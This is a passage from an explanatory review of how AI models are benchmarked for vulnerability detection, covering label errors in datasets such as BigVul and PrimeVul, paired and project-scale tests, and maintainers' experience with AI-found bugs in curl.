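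Seven of the 28 tasks use BLEU, which, like ROUGE-L, compares an answer's wording with a reference text. One of these tasks is writing YARA rules, which identify malware by patterns in its files. Two differently worded rules may catch the same files, while one wrong character can make a rule useless. GPT-5's BLEU score of 0.38 on this task therefore does not show how many of its rules would work. The researchers also used similarity scores to find failures, and people inspected fewer than 1.5% of the answers at that stage, so some answers counted as failures may be good ones with unusual wording.

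Tests that control the evidence are more informative. Vasan and colleagues gave models the findings from one intrusion and asked them to write these up in STIX, a standard format for sharing threat data. Every model added links between items that the findings did not support, even though there were no conflicting reports to reconcile.

*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) tested conflicts between detection programs instead of reports. Four programs labelled network connections, and a language model used the labels to decide whether each connection was an attack and, if so, what type. On 300 connections where the programs disagreed, a vote weighted by each program's known reliability was right at least 99% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 37% and passed the other 63% to a human analyst, so it gave almost no wrong answers but left unresolved most of the conflicts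 that the vote could settle. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and stronger models might do better. Threat reports are also harder to weigh than detection programs, because the reports' error rates are usually unknown.

Zhang then made three of the four programs give the same wrong label. The weighted vote fell to 7% accuracy, and no model that saw only the labels got above 13%. Llama and another small model reached 84–88% with an additional check against the raw traffic data. The hospital would face the same problem if most of its sources had copied one mistaken report. Comparing the copies would not reveal the mistake, so the analysts would need independent evidence, such as their own proxy log.

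## Judging single functions as vulnerable or safe

In the usual test of vulnerability detection, a model reads one function, a named block of code that does one job within a program, and classifies it as vulnerable or safe. Risse, Liu and Böhme's *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection, published in leading conferences and journals between 2020 and 2024, and found that 88% used this format. The datasets for these tests can contain hundreds of thousands of functions, too many for experts to label by hand.

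### From a security fix to a label

Most of the labels come from the history of open-source projects, where each saved change to the code is called a commit. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, describe the usual method:

1. Researchers collect commits that fix known vulnerabilities, for example from the National Vulnerability Database.
2. They find every function that each commit changed.
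3. They label the old version of each changed function as vulnerable.
4. They label the new version as safe, along with the functions that the commit left alone.

*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) observes that labelling functions from the commits that fix vulnerabilities replaces expert judgment with data processing, which is how the datasets grew so large. But a commit often changes more than the faulty code. In *VULVALIDATE*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trace one such commit in the compression library zstd. It added a check to one function to stop the program from writing past the end of a buffer, a reserved block of memory, but added only debugging log messages to three others. BigVul, one of the two most widely used datasets in the survey, labels all four functions as vulnerable.

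Other false labels come from edits that the fix makes necessary. If a repaired function needs an extra argument, such as the size of a buffer, every function that calls it has to change too. Risse and colleagues examined 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets and found a real vulnerability in 39 from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul. Edits required by a fix accounted for 48% of the wrong labels in BigVul, and unrelated edits accounted for 31%. The remaining 21% came from commits that hadn't fixed a vulnerability.

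These error rates depend on what counts as a vulnerable function. Estimates of the share of correct labels in Devign range from 24% (Ding and colleagues) to 80% (an earlier audit that also accepted functions that only call a vulnerable one). It can also be unclear which function contains the flaw. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) points out that a fix may add a check in one function to protect a dangerous operation in another. The changed function then looks mislabelled, even though the commit did fix a vulnerability.

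Duplicate functions are a separate problem. Researchers usually train a model on most of a dataset and test it on the rest, so a function that appears in both parts tests only the model's memory. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test data were copies of training functions, as were 18.9% in CVEfixes, another dataset. DiverseVul had already been filtered for duplicates by comparing a fingerprint of each function's text, but one extra space changes the fingerprint, and the share was still 3.3%.

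Near-copies are harder to catch than exact copies. Developers often fix the same mistake in several functions at once, and a random split can put one of these functions in the training data and another in the test data. It can also put a fixed function in the training data and its older, vulnerable version in the test data.

### PrimeVul and the fall from 68 to 3

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul in 2024 to avoid these faults. They merged four older datasets, removed spaces and line breaks before comparing fingerprints, and kept one copy of each function. They labelled a function as vulnerable only if it was the only one the commit changed, or if the vulnerability's public description pointed to it. In their own checks on samples of 50, the first rule was right 86% of the time and the second 92%. They also split the data by date, using the oldest 80% of functions for training and the newest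 10% for testing, and kept functions from the same commit together.

The researchers then fine-tuned StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on both datasets.

| Training data | Test data | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.3% | 96.2% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.1% | 97.1% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.1% | 97.0% |

The paper's best-known result, the drop from 68.3% to 3.1%, compares the same model on familiar and unfamiliar data. Comparing 68.3% with 18.1% is fairer, because both scores come from training on functions from the dataset being tested. That gap still has several causes, because PrimeVul has cleaner labels, fewer duplicates and a smaller share of vulnerable functions, and it splits training and test data by date. Accuracy hardly changed, because only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test functions are vulnerable, so calling every function safe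 would have scored 97.3%.

Ding and colleagues also measured how many vulnerabilities a model misses when it may wrongly flag at most 0.5% of the safe functions. StarCoder2 missed 89.6%. On the test set of 695 vulnerable and 25,216 safe functions, it would find about 72 vulnerabilities and raise up to 126 false alarms. A software company might be able to review that many alerts, but the model would miss about 623 vulnerabilities.

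StarCoder2 is now an old model, but the result is still a good reason to distrust high scores on BigVul, which many later papers kept using.

### Running the code to check the labels

Reading code by hand is slow, so most audits of these datasets covered 50 to 100 functions. Zhang and Chen had an agent, Claude Opus 5.0, try to trigger the flaw in each of the 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. The agent rebuilt the old version of the program, searched for an input that would make the function misbehave, and ran the same input on the repaired version.

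For the zstd commit, the agent found an input that made the old version write one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer. The repaired version returned an error instead. The fault was in the function that had received the new check, so the agent kept that function's "vulnerable" label. It also ran the changed lines in the other three functions, found no fault in them, and corrected their labels to "safe".

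| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 4,412 (40%) | 5,537 (92%) | 10,561 (56%) | 20,510 (57%) |
| Corrected | 4,730 (43%) | 87 (1%) | 2,002 (11%) | 6,819 (19%) |
| Unresolved | 1,758 (16%) | 380 (6%) | 6,382 (34%) | 8,520 (24%) |

Failing to trigger a flaw does not prove that a function is safe. Zhang and Chen therefore required further evidence before correcting a label, including proof that the disputed line had run and an explanation, based on the source code, of why the label was wrong. Cases without this evidence stayed unresolved, as did 539 for which the agent never got a usable run. Overall, 81% of the labels would be correct if every unresolved label were right, and 57% if every one were wrong.

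Two researchers, apparently the paper's only authors, judged 581 cases without seeing the agent's decisions. In each dataset, they supported at least 90% of its confirmations and 93% of its corrections. The agent also agreed with Risse and colleagues on 71 of the 92 BigVul functions that both had decided. In most of the disagreements, the agent had confirmed the function as vulnerable, while Risse and colleagues called it safe. One reason is that Zhang and Chen counted any real defect in a function, even one that differed from the published vulnerability or that an attacker might be unable to reach. A security team would probably want a stricter definition.

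The corrected labels changed the scores of existing detectors. LineVul, a fine-tuned code model, had an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul with the original labels, but the same predictions had an F1 of 0.59 with the corrected ones. Precision fell from 0.91 to 0.47, while recall hardly changed. The model had apparently learned to recognise functions that security fixes tend to touch, which the original labels counted as vulnerable.

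### Functions from outside the training data

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models trained on one dataset can find vulnerabilities in another. Its benchmark, BenchVul, has 50 vulnerable functions and 50 repaired versions for each of the 25 weakness types that MITRE ranks as most dangerous. Half the functions are vulnerable, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. The team also built a training set, TitanVul, by merging seven public datasets and using language models to filter out doubtful fixes. The table shows the accuracy of UniXcoder, a small code model, after training on different datasets.

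| Training data | Test data from the same dataset | BenchVul |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| CVEfixes | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| PrimeVul | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| TitanVul | 0.58 | 0.77 |

The model trained on BigVul did best on its own test data and worst on BenchVul, where it flagged 91% of the vulnerable functions and about 87% of the repaired ones. The models trained on PrimeVul and TitanVul scored higher on BenchVul than on their own test data, so BenchVul is not simply a harder test. Programming language explains only a little of the BigVul model's poor result. BigVul contains C and C++ code while BenchVul covers several languages, but the model's accuracy on BenchVul's C and C++ functions alone was still only 0.55.

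For weaknesses where fewer than 50 real examples could be found, BenchVul includes artificial ones that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote and GPT-4o checked. Adding artificial examples to TitanVul raised UniXcoder's accuracy from 0.77 to 0.87. Because the same method produced part of the test, some of this gain may come from learning how the generated code looks. BenchVul's vulnerable functions were also chosen so that the flaw is visible without the rest of the program, and such functions may be rare in real software.

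### Why one function is rarely enough

Risse and colleagues argue that the usual test asks a question that often has no answer. One of their examples is a function from TensorFlow Lite, software for running machine-learning models on small devices. The following is a simplified version:

```c
int slice_size(int input_size, int num_splits) {
    return input_size / num_splits;
}
```

If `num_splits` is zero, the division crashes the program. If another function reads this number from a file and passes it on unchecked, an attacker could crash the program with a file that contains a zero. The attack is impossible if every function that calls `slice_size` rules out zero beforehand. `slice_size` is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from these three lines whether the program is vulnerable.

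Two security researchers on the team spent more than 150 hours examining the 300 sampled functions and found that 151 were truly vulnerable. Confirming each of the 151 required information from outside the function, usually what another function does or what values the arguments can take. The team then took 90 functions labelled safe and, for 82 of them, invented a plausible surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable.

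This argument is a strong reason not to treat the labels as facts about single functions, but some judgments about them are still better than guesses. A reviewer who sees an unchecked division can reasonably say it is probably a flaw, because programmers often forget such checks. Missing context limits how accurate a model can be, and nobody has measured that limit.

Word counts may partly explain why some models scored so high. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only how often each word occurred in a function, not the order of the words. It reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, where the best published result was 0.96. On DiverseVul it reached only 0.11, where the best published result was 0.48, so word counts do not explain every result.

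A function's length is also a clue to whether it is vulnerable. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in PrimeVul's training data, 0.27% of the shortest fifth of functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth. Ranking functions by length alone separated vulnerable from safe ones about as well as CodeBERT, a widely used fine-tuned model, did.

### The paired test

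A paired test shows a model the vulnerable and repaired versions of the same function separately, and gives credit only if the model flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one. A function's words and length help the model much less here because the two versions are so similar. In PrimeVul, paired versions share at least 80% of their text. *Beyond the Diff* (2026) introduces a dataset in which they differ by a median of two statements.

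There are four possible outcomes for each pair. The model can get both versions right, flag both, clear both, or reverse them by clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the repaired one. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, compare these outcomes with those of an imaginary detector that ignores the code. It flags every function with the same probability p, whichever version it sees. Such a baseline is called a null model. Because its two answers are independent, their probabilities multiply:

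- correct pair: p × (1 − p)
- reversed pair: (1 − p) × p
- both flagged: p²
- both cleared: (1 − p)²

Its F1 follows from the same assumption. Half of all the functions are vulnerable, and the detector flags both kinds equally often, so its precision is 1/2. It flags a share p of the vulnerable functions, so its recall is p:

F1 = 2 × ½ × p / (½ + p) = 2p / (1 + 2p)

When a detector flags functions at random with probability p, its F1 rises with p. At p = 0.5, its F1 is 0.50 and it gets 25% of pairs right. At p = 1, it flags every function, so its F1 reaches 0.67 but it gets no pairs right. A detector can therefore improve its F1 on such a test just by flagging more functions.

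### How models compare with a coin toss

Cichoń and Dmitruk gave seven large models 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions from several sources. They asked about each function three times and took the majority verdict. The table shows how many pairs had each outcome for five of the models, and the expected results for two versions of the null model.

| Detector | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 |
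|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 111 | 819 | 51 | 19 | 0.672 |
| Grok 4.3 | 254 | 530 | 179 | 37 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 177 | 533 | 271 | 19 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-8B | 207 | 443 | 237 | 112 | 0.590 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 102 | 411 | 453 | 34 | 0.524 |
| Flags everything | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Coin toss | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0.500 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 in the table, but it got only 11.1% of the pairs right. It flagged 930 of the vulnerable functions and 838 of the repaired ones, for a recall of 93% and a precision of 53%. A program that flags every function would have almost the same F1. GPT-5.2 still flagged 819 of those 930 vulnerable functions (88%) after the fix, so a developer could rarely use it to confirm that a repair had worked.

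The share of correct pairs can also mislead. A coin toss would get 25% of pairs right, a higher share than 65 of the 68 models in the study, but it would reverse another 25%. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract reversed pairs from correct ones to get a net score, which is zero for the null model whatever the value of p. GPT-5.2's net score is 0.09 and Grok 4.3's is 0.22. When GPT-5.2 gave the two versions different verdicts, it was right in 111 of 130 cases. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8 but reversed six times as many, so its net score is lower.

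The same correction applies to an older result. Ding and colleagues likened GPT-4 to random guessing because it got 12.9% of PrimeVul's pairs right, while random answers got 22.7%. But GPT-4 reversed only 8.3% of the pairs, compared with 24.7% for random answers, so it told the versions apart slightly better than chance, though not well enough to be useful.

Results were low on every benchmark. Cichoń and Dmitruk ran the seven models on their own set of pairs and five published sets, for a total of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The models judged both versions correctly in 6% to 25% of pairs, and F1 ranged from 0.36 to 0.68. Across the combinations, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often a model flagged both versions as vulnerable, but only 0.16 with how often it judged both correctly.

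The researchers also tested 61 open models with up to 36 billion parameters, which got between 0% and 27% of the pairs right. Security training did not help, as the seven security-trained models among these had net scores between −0.03 and 0.04. For 37 of all 68 models, the net score was too close to zero to rule out chance.

The evaluation pipeline mattered less than it did in the audit by Berriche and colleagues. Using a language model to read the verdicts changed the share of correct pairs by a median of 0.001. Raising GPT-5.2's output limit from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens added about 0.02, within the margin of error. However, Cichoń and Dmitruk used a single prompt. Asking the model to flag only flaws it could demonstrate might well produce fewer alarms, but the effect on the net score is unknown.

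### What a low pair score means

A model may fail a pair because it cannot recognise the flaw, because it lacks the context it needs, or because the label is wrong.

Wrong labels are the easiest explanation to test. If a commit changed nothing relevant in a function, both versions are equally safe, and a model that calls both safe is right but gets no credit. Wrong labels cannot explain most of the failures on PrimeVul, because Zhang and Chen confirmed 92% of its vulnerable labels and the seven models still failed on 82–93% of the pairs. The models did no better on SecLLMHolmes, a set of 33 hand-picked pairs.

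The "safe" labels are less certain because a repaired function may contain a second flaw. *Beyond the Diff* has a separate category for repaired functions that a later security fix changed again. Some of the 838 repaired functions that GPT-5.2 flagged may therefore be vulnerable. Checking them would show whether the model raises false alarms or finds flaws that the dataset's makers missed.

Missing context probably explains more of the failures. *Mono* (2025) describes fixes that nobody could recognise as fixes from the original code, including one that changes a single assignment. Given a function before and after such a fix, a model has no good basis for telling which version is vulnerable.

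Other pairs should be easier than the argument about calling context suggests. Suppose a developer repairs `slice_size` by adding a check for zero. The new version is safe regardless of its callers, while the old one is safe only if they rule out zero. A model that assumed careless callers would label both versions correctly. In a longer function, though, it would find other possible flaws in both versions. Risse and colleagues could invent a harmful context for 82 of 90 functions labelled safe, so such a model would flag nearly everything, much as GPT-5.2 did.

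Access to the rest of the program may help. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5, which could search the whole project, got 42.0% of 200 PrimeVul pairs right. Claude Opus 4.8 got 9% when it saw only the function. The comparison is rough because the agent used a newer model, a different procedure and a different sample of pairs. Even with the added context, the four models tested in *SBVUL* falsely reported a flaw in 23–61% of the repaired functions.

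A higher published figure, 64% of PrimeVul's pairs, is not comparable with these because the system behind it, Phoenix, used a specification that drew on the answer. Pinzger and colleagues explain that Phoenix first wrote this specification of correct behaviour from the vulnerable and fixed versions of the function, the description of the vulnerability and the message attached to the fix.

Matching verdicts are also direct evidence that the models distinguish poorly between a vulnerable function and its repaired version. Of the 68 models, 64 gave both versions the same verdict more often than would happen by chance if they judged each version independently. The models were mostly responding to the text that the versions share, and the repair seldom changed their answer.

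Older fine-tuned detectors are also misled by a function's length. Bian and colleagues tested them on PrimeVul's pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, checking which version received the higher vulnerability score, so the results did not depend on the cutoff for calling a function vulnerable. CodeBERT and three similar models scored the repaired version higher in more than half of the test pairs, because most repairs add code and the models had learned that longer functions are more often vulnerable. When a repair made the function more than 15% longer, CodeBERT ranked only 25.8% of the pairs correctly. Adding empty comments to a vulnerable function also raised its score, although comments do not affect how a program runs. Bian and colleagues designed a training method that reduces the effect of length, but it still ranked only 59.4% of all pairs correctly.

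### Information that the verdict leaves out

A model's verdict may not reflect everything the model has computed about the code. As the model processes a function, it produces activations, which are lists of numbers that later steps use to generate the answer. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes these activations as input, to pick out the vulnerable version in a pair, and tested it on projects left out of its training data.

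For six open models, the probe identified the vulnerable version of a function in 81–82% of pairs. The models' own answers were right in 50–57% of pairs, with ties counted as random guesses. But the repaired version was longer in 87.5% of pairs, so always labelling the shorter function as vulnerable would have been more accurate than the probe.

The researchers therefore looked at 564 pairs whose versions differed in length by less than 5%. Across 67 models, the probe's median accuracy on these pairs was 78%, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies. On 125 pairs where the repair had removed code, the probe's median was only 55%, close to guessing. The probe seems to detect code that repairs typically add, such as checks, which is useful evidence about a function but not the same as understanding the flaw.

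The probe also had an easier task than the models. It was trained on labelled pairs and only had to pick the version more likely to be vulnerable, while the models had to judge each function on its own without any training for the test. Even so, the probe's success on pairs of similar length shows that missing context does not fully explain the low scores, because the function's text contains some information that the verdicts do not reflect. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not alter the activations to see whether the verdicts would change, so it is unknown whether the models use this information.

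## Finding vulnerabilities in whole software projects

Whether `slice_size`, the three-line function with the unchecked division, is dangerous depends on whether the code that calls it can pass it a zero. An agent can check this as a person would, by reading the calling code in the project's repository, which holds all of its source code. It may also be able to run the program with a zero and see what happens. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent uses the result of each step, such as a code search or a test run, to choose the next.

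An agent's output is also different. It is a list of reports, each describing a suspected flaw somewhere in the project, with no verdict on the rest of the code. Researchers can measure recall only on vulnerabilities they already know about. They evaluate the reports by the false discovery rate, which is the share of reports that are wrong (1 minus precision). At a false discovery rate of 80%, a reviewer reads five reports on average to find one real flaw.

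### Eleven tools on the same code

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven tools. Four are traditional static analysers, which search code for known patterns without running it. Five are specialised methods that build a language model into a fixed procedure. In IRIS, for example, a model lists the functions where outside input enters a program and those where it could do harm, then CodeQL, a traditional analyser, looks for paths between them. The other two are general coding agents without web search: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

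The first test used 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types, 110 in C and C++ code and 155 in Java. The table shows results for five of the tools. IRIS and RepoAudit, another specialised method, used GPT-5.4 here. Each handles only some languages and weakness types.

| Tool | Found, C/C++ | Precision | Found, Java | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 66 of 110 | 40% | 99 of 155 | 52% |
| Claude Code | 65 of 110 | 27% | 127 of 155 | 33% |
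| CodeQL | 15 of 110 | 1% | 22 of 155 | 10% |
| RepoAudit | 2 of 110 | 3% | not tested | not tested |
| IRIS | not tested | not tested | 33 of 105 | 7% |

The precision figures are probably too low, because a warning that matched no known vulnerability counted as false even if it described another real flaw.

RepoAudit found 2 vulnerabilities and Codex found 66, although both used the same model. RepoAudit has the model describe paths through the code in a set format, then applies fixed rules to the descriptions. Many of these descriptions were incomplete, or the next step could not read them. A poor result from a tool like this is therefore weak evidence about the model's ability.

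The agents mostly missed vulnerabilities because they had not recognised or examined the relevant functions. In one case, a function allocated memory with the project's own function, `nlmsg_new`, and returned without releasing it. Both agents searched the file of more than 17,000 lines but overlooked `nlmsg_new`. Li and colleagues then gave the tools a list of each project's functions for allocating and releasing memory. Recall on the 50 memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% for Codex, from 80% to 96% for Claude Code and from 6% to 56% for CodeQL. A project's own developers could write such a list, so the first results understate what the agents could do for them.

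### False reports in current projects

Li and colleagues also ran the tools on 24 current projects or parts of projects, including sections of the Linux kernel. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities these contain, so this test measures only how many warnings were false. Codex gave 44 warnings, of which 9 were false (20%), and Claude Code gave 131, of which 103 were false (79%). The specialised methods had false discovery rates of 79% to 100%, even with GPT-5.4. CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings on one media project, gpac, and 4,827 of them were about missing checks for a value that, by the project's conventions, the functions being called never return.

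Codex's figure needs some caution because Codex labelled the warnings "real" or "false", including its own. The researchers checked 621 of the labels and agreed with 94%. They sampled up to five of each label for each tool and project, which should cover most of Codex's own warnings, but they don't report the rate of agreement for those separately. The test also doesn't show whether Codex gave few warnings because it was careful or because it missed many vulnerabilities.

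Across all the tools, 63% of false warnings came from mistaking harmless code for dangerous code, but an older version of IRIS with GPT-4 produced nearly half of these. Claude Code's errors were more varied. Of its 103 false warnings, 43 were of this kind, 20 came from losing track of what other functions do, and 19 came from overlooking a safeguard. An agent with access to the whole repository may still not read the calling function. For example, Claude Code reported a memory leak because a function returned early without releasing memory, although its caller released it.

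Codex cost an average of $5.38 per project and Claude Code $9.67, and each took about 15 minutes. That is about $3.70 per warning judged real for Codex and $8.30 for Claude Code, excluding the time people spend reading false warnings. RepoAudit with an older Claude model averaged $173 per project and cost $1,248 on its most expensive one. Newer models have since overtaken those used by both agents. Each tool ran only once, so chance may explain part of the gap between Codex and Claude Code.

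### Grading the reason as well as the place

Li and colleagues counted a known vulnerability as found if the tool reported the right points in the code, but this can give a tool credit for a flaw it did not find. *ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a mail program. One function asks a helper for memory to hold a list of messages. If it asks for memory for zero messages, the helper returns a null pointer, an address that leads nowhere, and the program fails when it tries to use the list. The developers fixed this by adding a check. The same function also uses a second pointer, which could be null for an unrelated reason. A report about the second pointer would match the first flaw's function, CWE type and even one of its lines, but a developer who acted on it would leave the first flaw in place.

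ChainVul is a benchmark of 1,000 real C and C++ vulnerabilities that compares each report with a "root cause chain". The chain for the mail program has three conditions:

1. Source: the helper returns a null pointer.
2. Propagation: the function stores this pointer as its message list.
3. Sink: the function uses the list.

Formally, a chain is a pair (Λ, Φ), where Λ is a set of code statements and Φ is the set of conditions. The flaw cannot occur without the key statements in Λ, and the other statements only connect them. A report gets credit if it cites every key statement and its explanation meets every condition. It may trace the flaw forwards from the helper or backwards from the failure.

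A model gets a pair right if it produces a matching report for the vulnerable version and no matching report for the repaired one. This is fairer than the function-level paired test in one respect, because a model is not penalized for reporting a different, real flaw in the repaired code. However, it is also not penalized for reporting a different flaw that does not exist, so the pair score does not measure false alarms in general.

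GPT-5.3-Codex extracted the chains. People checked 100 of them and found that they contained 88% of the key statements on average, and that 98 had the right conditions.

To test how much the grading method matters, Sun and colleagues had people judge whether each of 400 reports described the intended vulnerability. The researchers compared these judgments with a rule that accepts every report and with chain grading by GPT-5.5.

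| Model that wrote the reports | Loose rule agrees with people | Chain grading agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning | 40% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35% | 73% |

The loose rule accepts every report, so its only mistakes are crediting reports that don't deserve it, which it did for 42% of GPT-5.5's reports and 65% of Qwen's. Chain grading still misjudged between 22% and 34% of reports. The paper reports an improvement of around 30 points, but the four gains average 25. Replacing the automatic grades with human ones did not change the order of the models, which is reassuring because GPT-5.5 was both the grader and one of the models being graded.

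ChainVul also helps to explain the low scores on single functions. For 60% of its vulnerabilities, the relevant code extends beyond what the fix changed. Supplying the extra code in these cases raised the share of correct pairs by 6 to 16 percentage points. But even in the cases they got wrong, agents with access to the repository had looked at 87% of the key statements, so their errors came mostly from misinterpreting code they had seen. Li and colleagues found instead that agents often never reached the relevant code. Project size may explain the difference, since ChainVul excludes repositories larger than 200 megabytes.

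### Checking a report by running the code

Running a program gives stronger evidence of a vulnerability than a convincing explanation, which can still be wrong. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes an open-source system that runs the program to test each reported vulnerability that passes earlier checks. Korda and Evron ran the system on eight projects, including OpenSSL and WordPress, with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

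| Stage | What remains |
|---|---|
| All functions | 64,132 |
| Functions that outside input can reach | 2,281 |
| Functions where the model thinks such input could do harm | 586 |
| Flagged as potentially vulnerable | 376 |
| Still plausible after a simulated attack | 190 |
| Reproduced by running code | 144 |

An ordinary program does the first round of filtering, which keeps the cost down. In the simulated attack, the model reasons through several attempts by a remote attacker who has a browser and no special access, and drops the finding if none of the attempts would harm anyone but the attacker. The model writes a test in the last stage, along with an isolated environment to run it in. If the test breaks for technical reasons, the model can try to repair it up to three times. The whole evaluation cost $1,461, or about $10 for each reproduced finding.

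The 46 findings that OpenAnt could not reproduce are not all false. Only 13 tests ran and failed to show the flaw. Another 24 were inconclusive, 8 ended in errors, and 1 was blocked by a protection. Some flaws depend on exact timing or on several connected services, which are hard to recreate in a small test environment.

A successful run is much better evidence than a model's opinion, but Korda and Evron go too far in calling it independent validation. The same family of models wrote the report, the test and the environment, and the test itself reports whether it succeeded. The test could succeed because the environment lacks a protection that a real installation has. When Zhang and Chen checked dataset labels, they could run the same input on the repaired program as a control, but a newly found flaw has no repaired program to compare against. Korda and Evron do not report how many of the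 144 findings the projects' maintainers accepted, or how many real flaws the earlier stages discarded.

### Discoveries that other people have checked

Outside reviewers have checked far larger numbers of findings from newer models. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected companies access, through Project Glasswing, to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding vulnerabilities for general release. Cloudflare and Mozilla have since used it to find hundreds of vulnerabilities in their own code, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*, which does not give the number of reports they rejected.

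Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. An early update from Anthropic lists 23,019 findings, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. The review did not cover the nearly 17,000 findings with lower ratings, so the 90.6% rate cannot be applied to them.

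Others have questioned these numbers. The security expert Bruce Schneier points out that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched when the update appeared, and he calls Anthropic's withholding of the details "a big problem" (Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). VulnCheck, a security company, counted 202 fixed findings in 113 projects after five months and noted that Anthropic's public record had more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. It therefore doubts a later claim that 91.4% of findings were valid. These counts are a good reason to ask for the details, but they do not show that the reviewers were wrong, because a duplicate may be a real vulnerability that someone else reported first, and a real flaw can wait months for a patch.

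Maintainers, the developers in charge of a project, apply a stricter test. The most detailed public record comes from curl, a program and code library for transferring data that has perhaps thirty billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, reports how the curl team checked and judged each batch of findings. The figures below come from his *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) and *curl on OSS-Scanner*, and from his *Daniel's week* newsletters of April 11 and June 12, 2026.

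| Reports on curl in 2026 | Number | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One week's reports, April | 7 | 1 |
| Mythos scan, May | 5 | 1 |
| Engineer from Trail of Bits working with OpenAI, June | 22 issues | 1 after about a week |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

Of the 45 findings in the November batch, 5 were vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs, so 91% were correct if any real problem counts, but only 11% if it must be a vulnerability. Three others were not bugs. The last was backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the flaw it warned about. The curl team had also recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. Definitions do not fully explain the difference in results, however, because the outside firms confirmed most of the findings they checked as serious, while all five vulnerabilities in the curl batch were minor.

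The low yield of the May scan is also weak evidence about Mythos in general, because other AI tools had already removed the easier bugs from curl. Those tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more of the problems were confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the other AI tools, but he considers all of them far better than traditional analysers.

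By November the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in the project's entire history up to early May. Stenberg describes researchers as using AI extensively but does not say how many of the 81 were found with it. In September an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported a memory error in curl's handling of HTTP/2, a common web protocol. Stenberg writes in *Category Archives: Security* that the team confirmed it within hours, rated it high severity and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The previous curl vulnerability with that rating dated from October 2023.

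### The cost of reading the reports

For much of 2025, curl's main problem with AI was reports of vulnerabilities that didn't exist. The project paid between $500 and $10,000 for a valid report, which encouraged people to submit whatever a chatbot produced. According to LWN, Stenberg asked people to declare their use of AI, but they stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. He also tried bans, which failed because anyone could open a new account. The project ended the payments in January 2026. In its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed incentives to "make up 'problems' in bad faith".

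The reports improved from about March, but the maintainers' work increased. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, says the project was receiving more than one report a day in late May, double the 2025 rate. For each plausible report, someone has to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code and draft a public advisory. An invented vulnerability needs only the first step. A higher share of valid reports can therefore mean more work for the maintainers, and precision does not measure that work.

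AI systems also find many problems that no user has run into, often ones triggered by unlikely combinations of options. Some of the patches in the November batch were almost exactly right, but people had to write most of the fixes. Since 26 October the curl team has handled minor vulnerabilities in public so that more people can help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers more time to use a flaw before the fixed version comes out.

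### Strong discovery and weak verdicts

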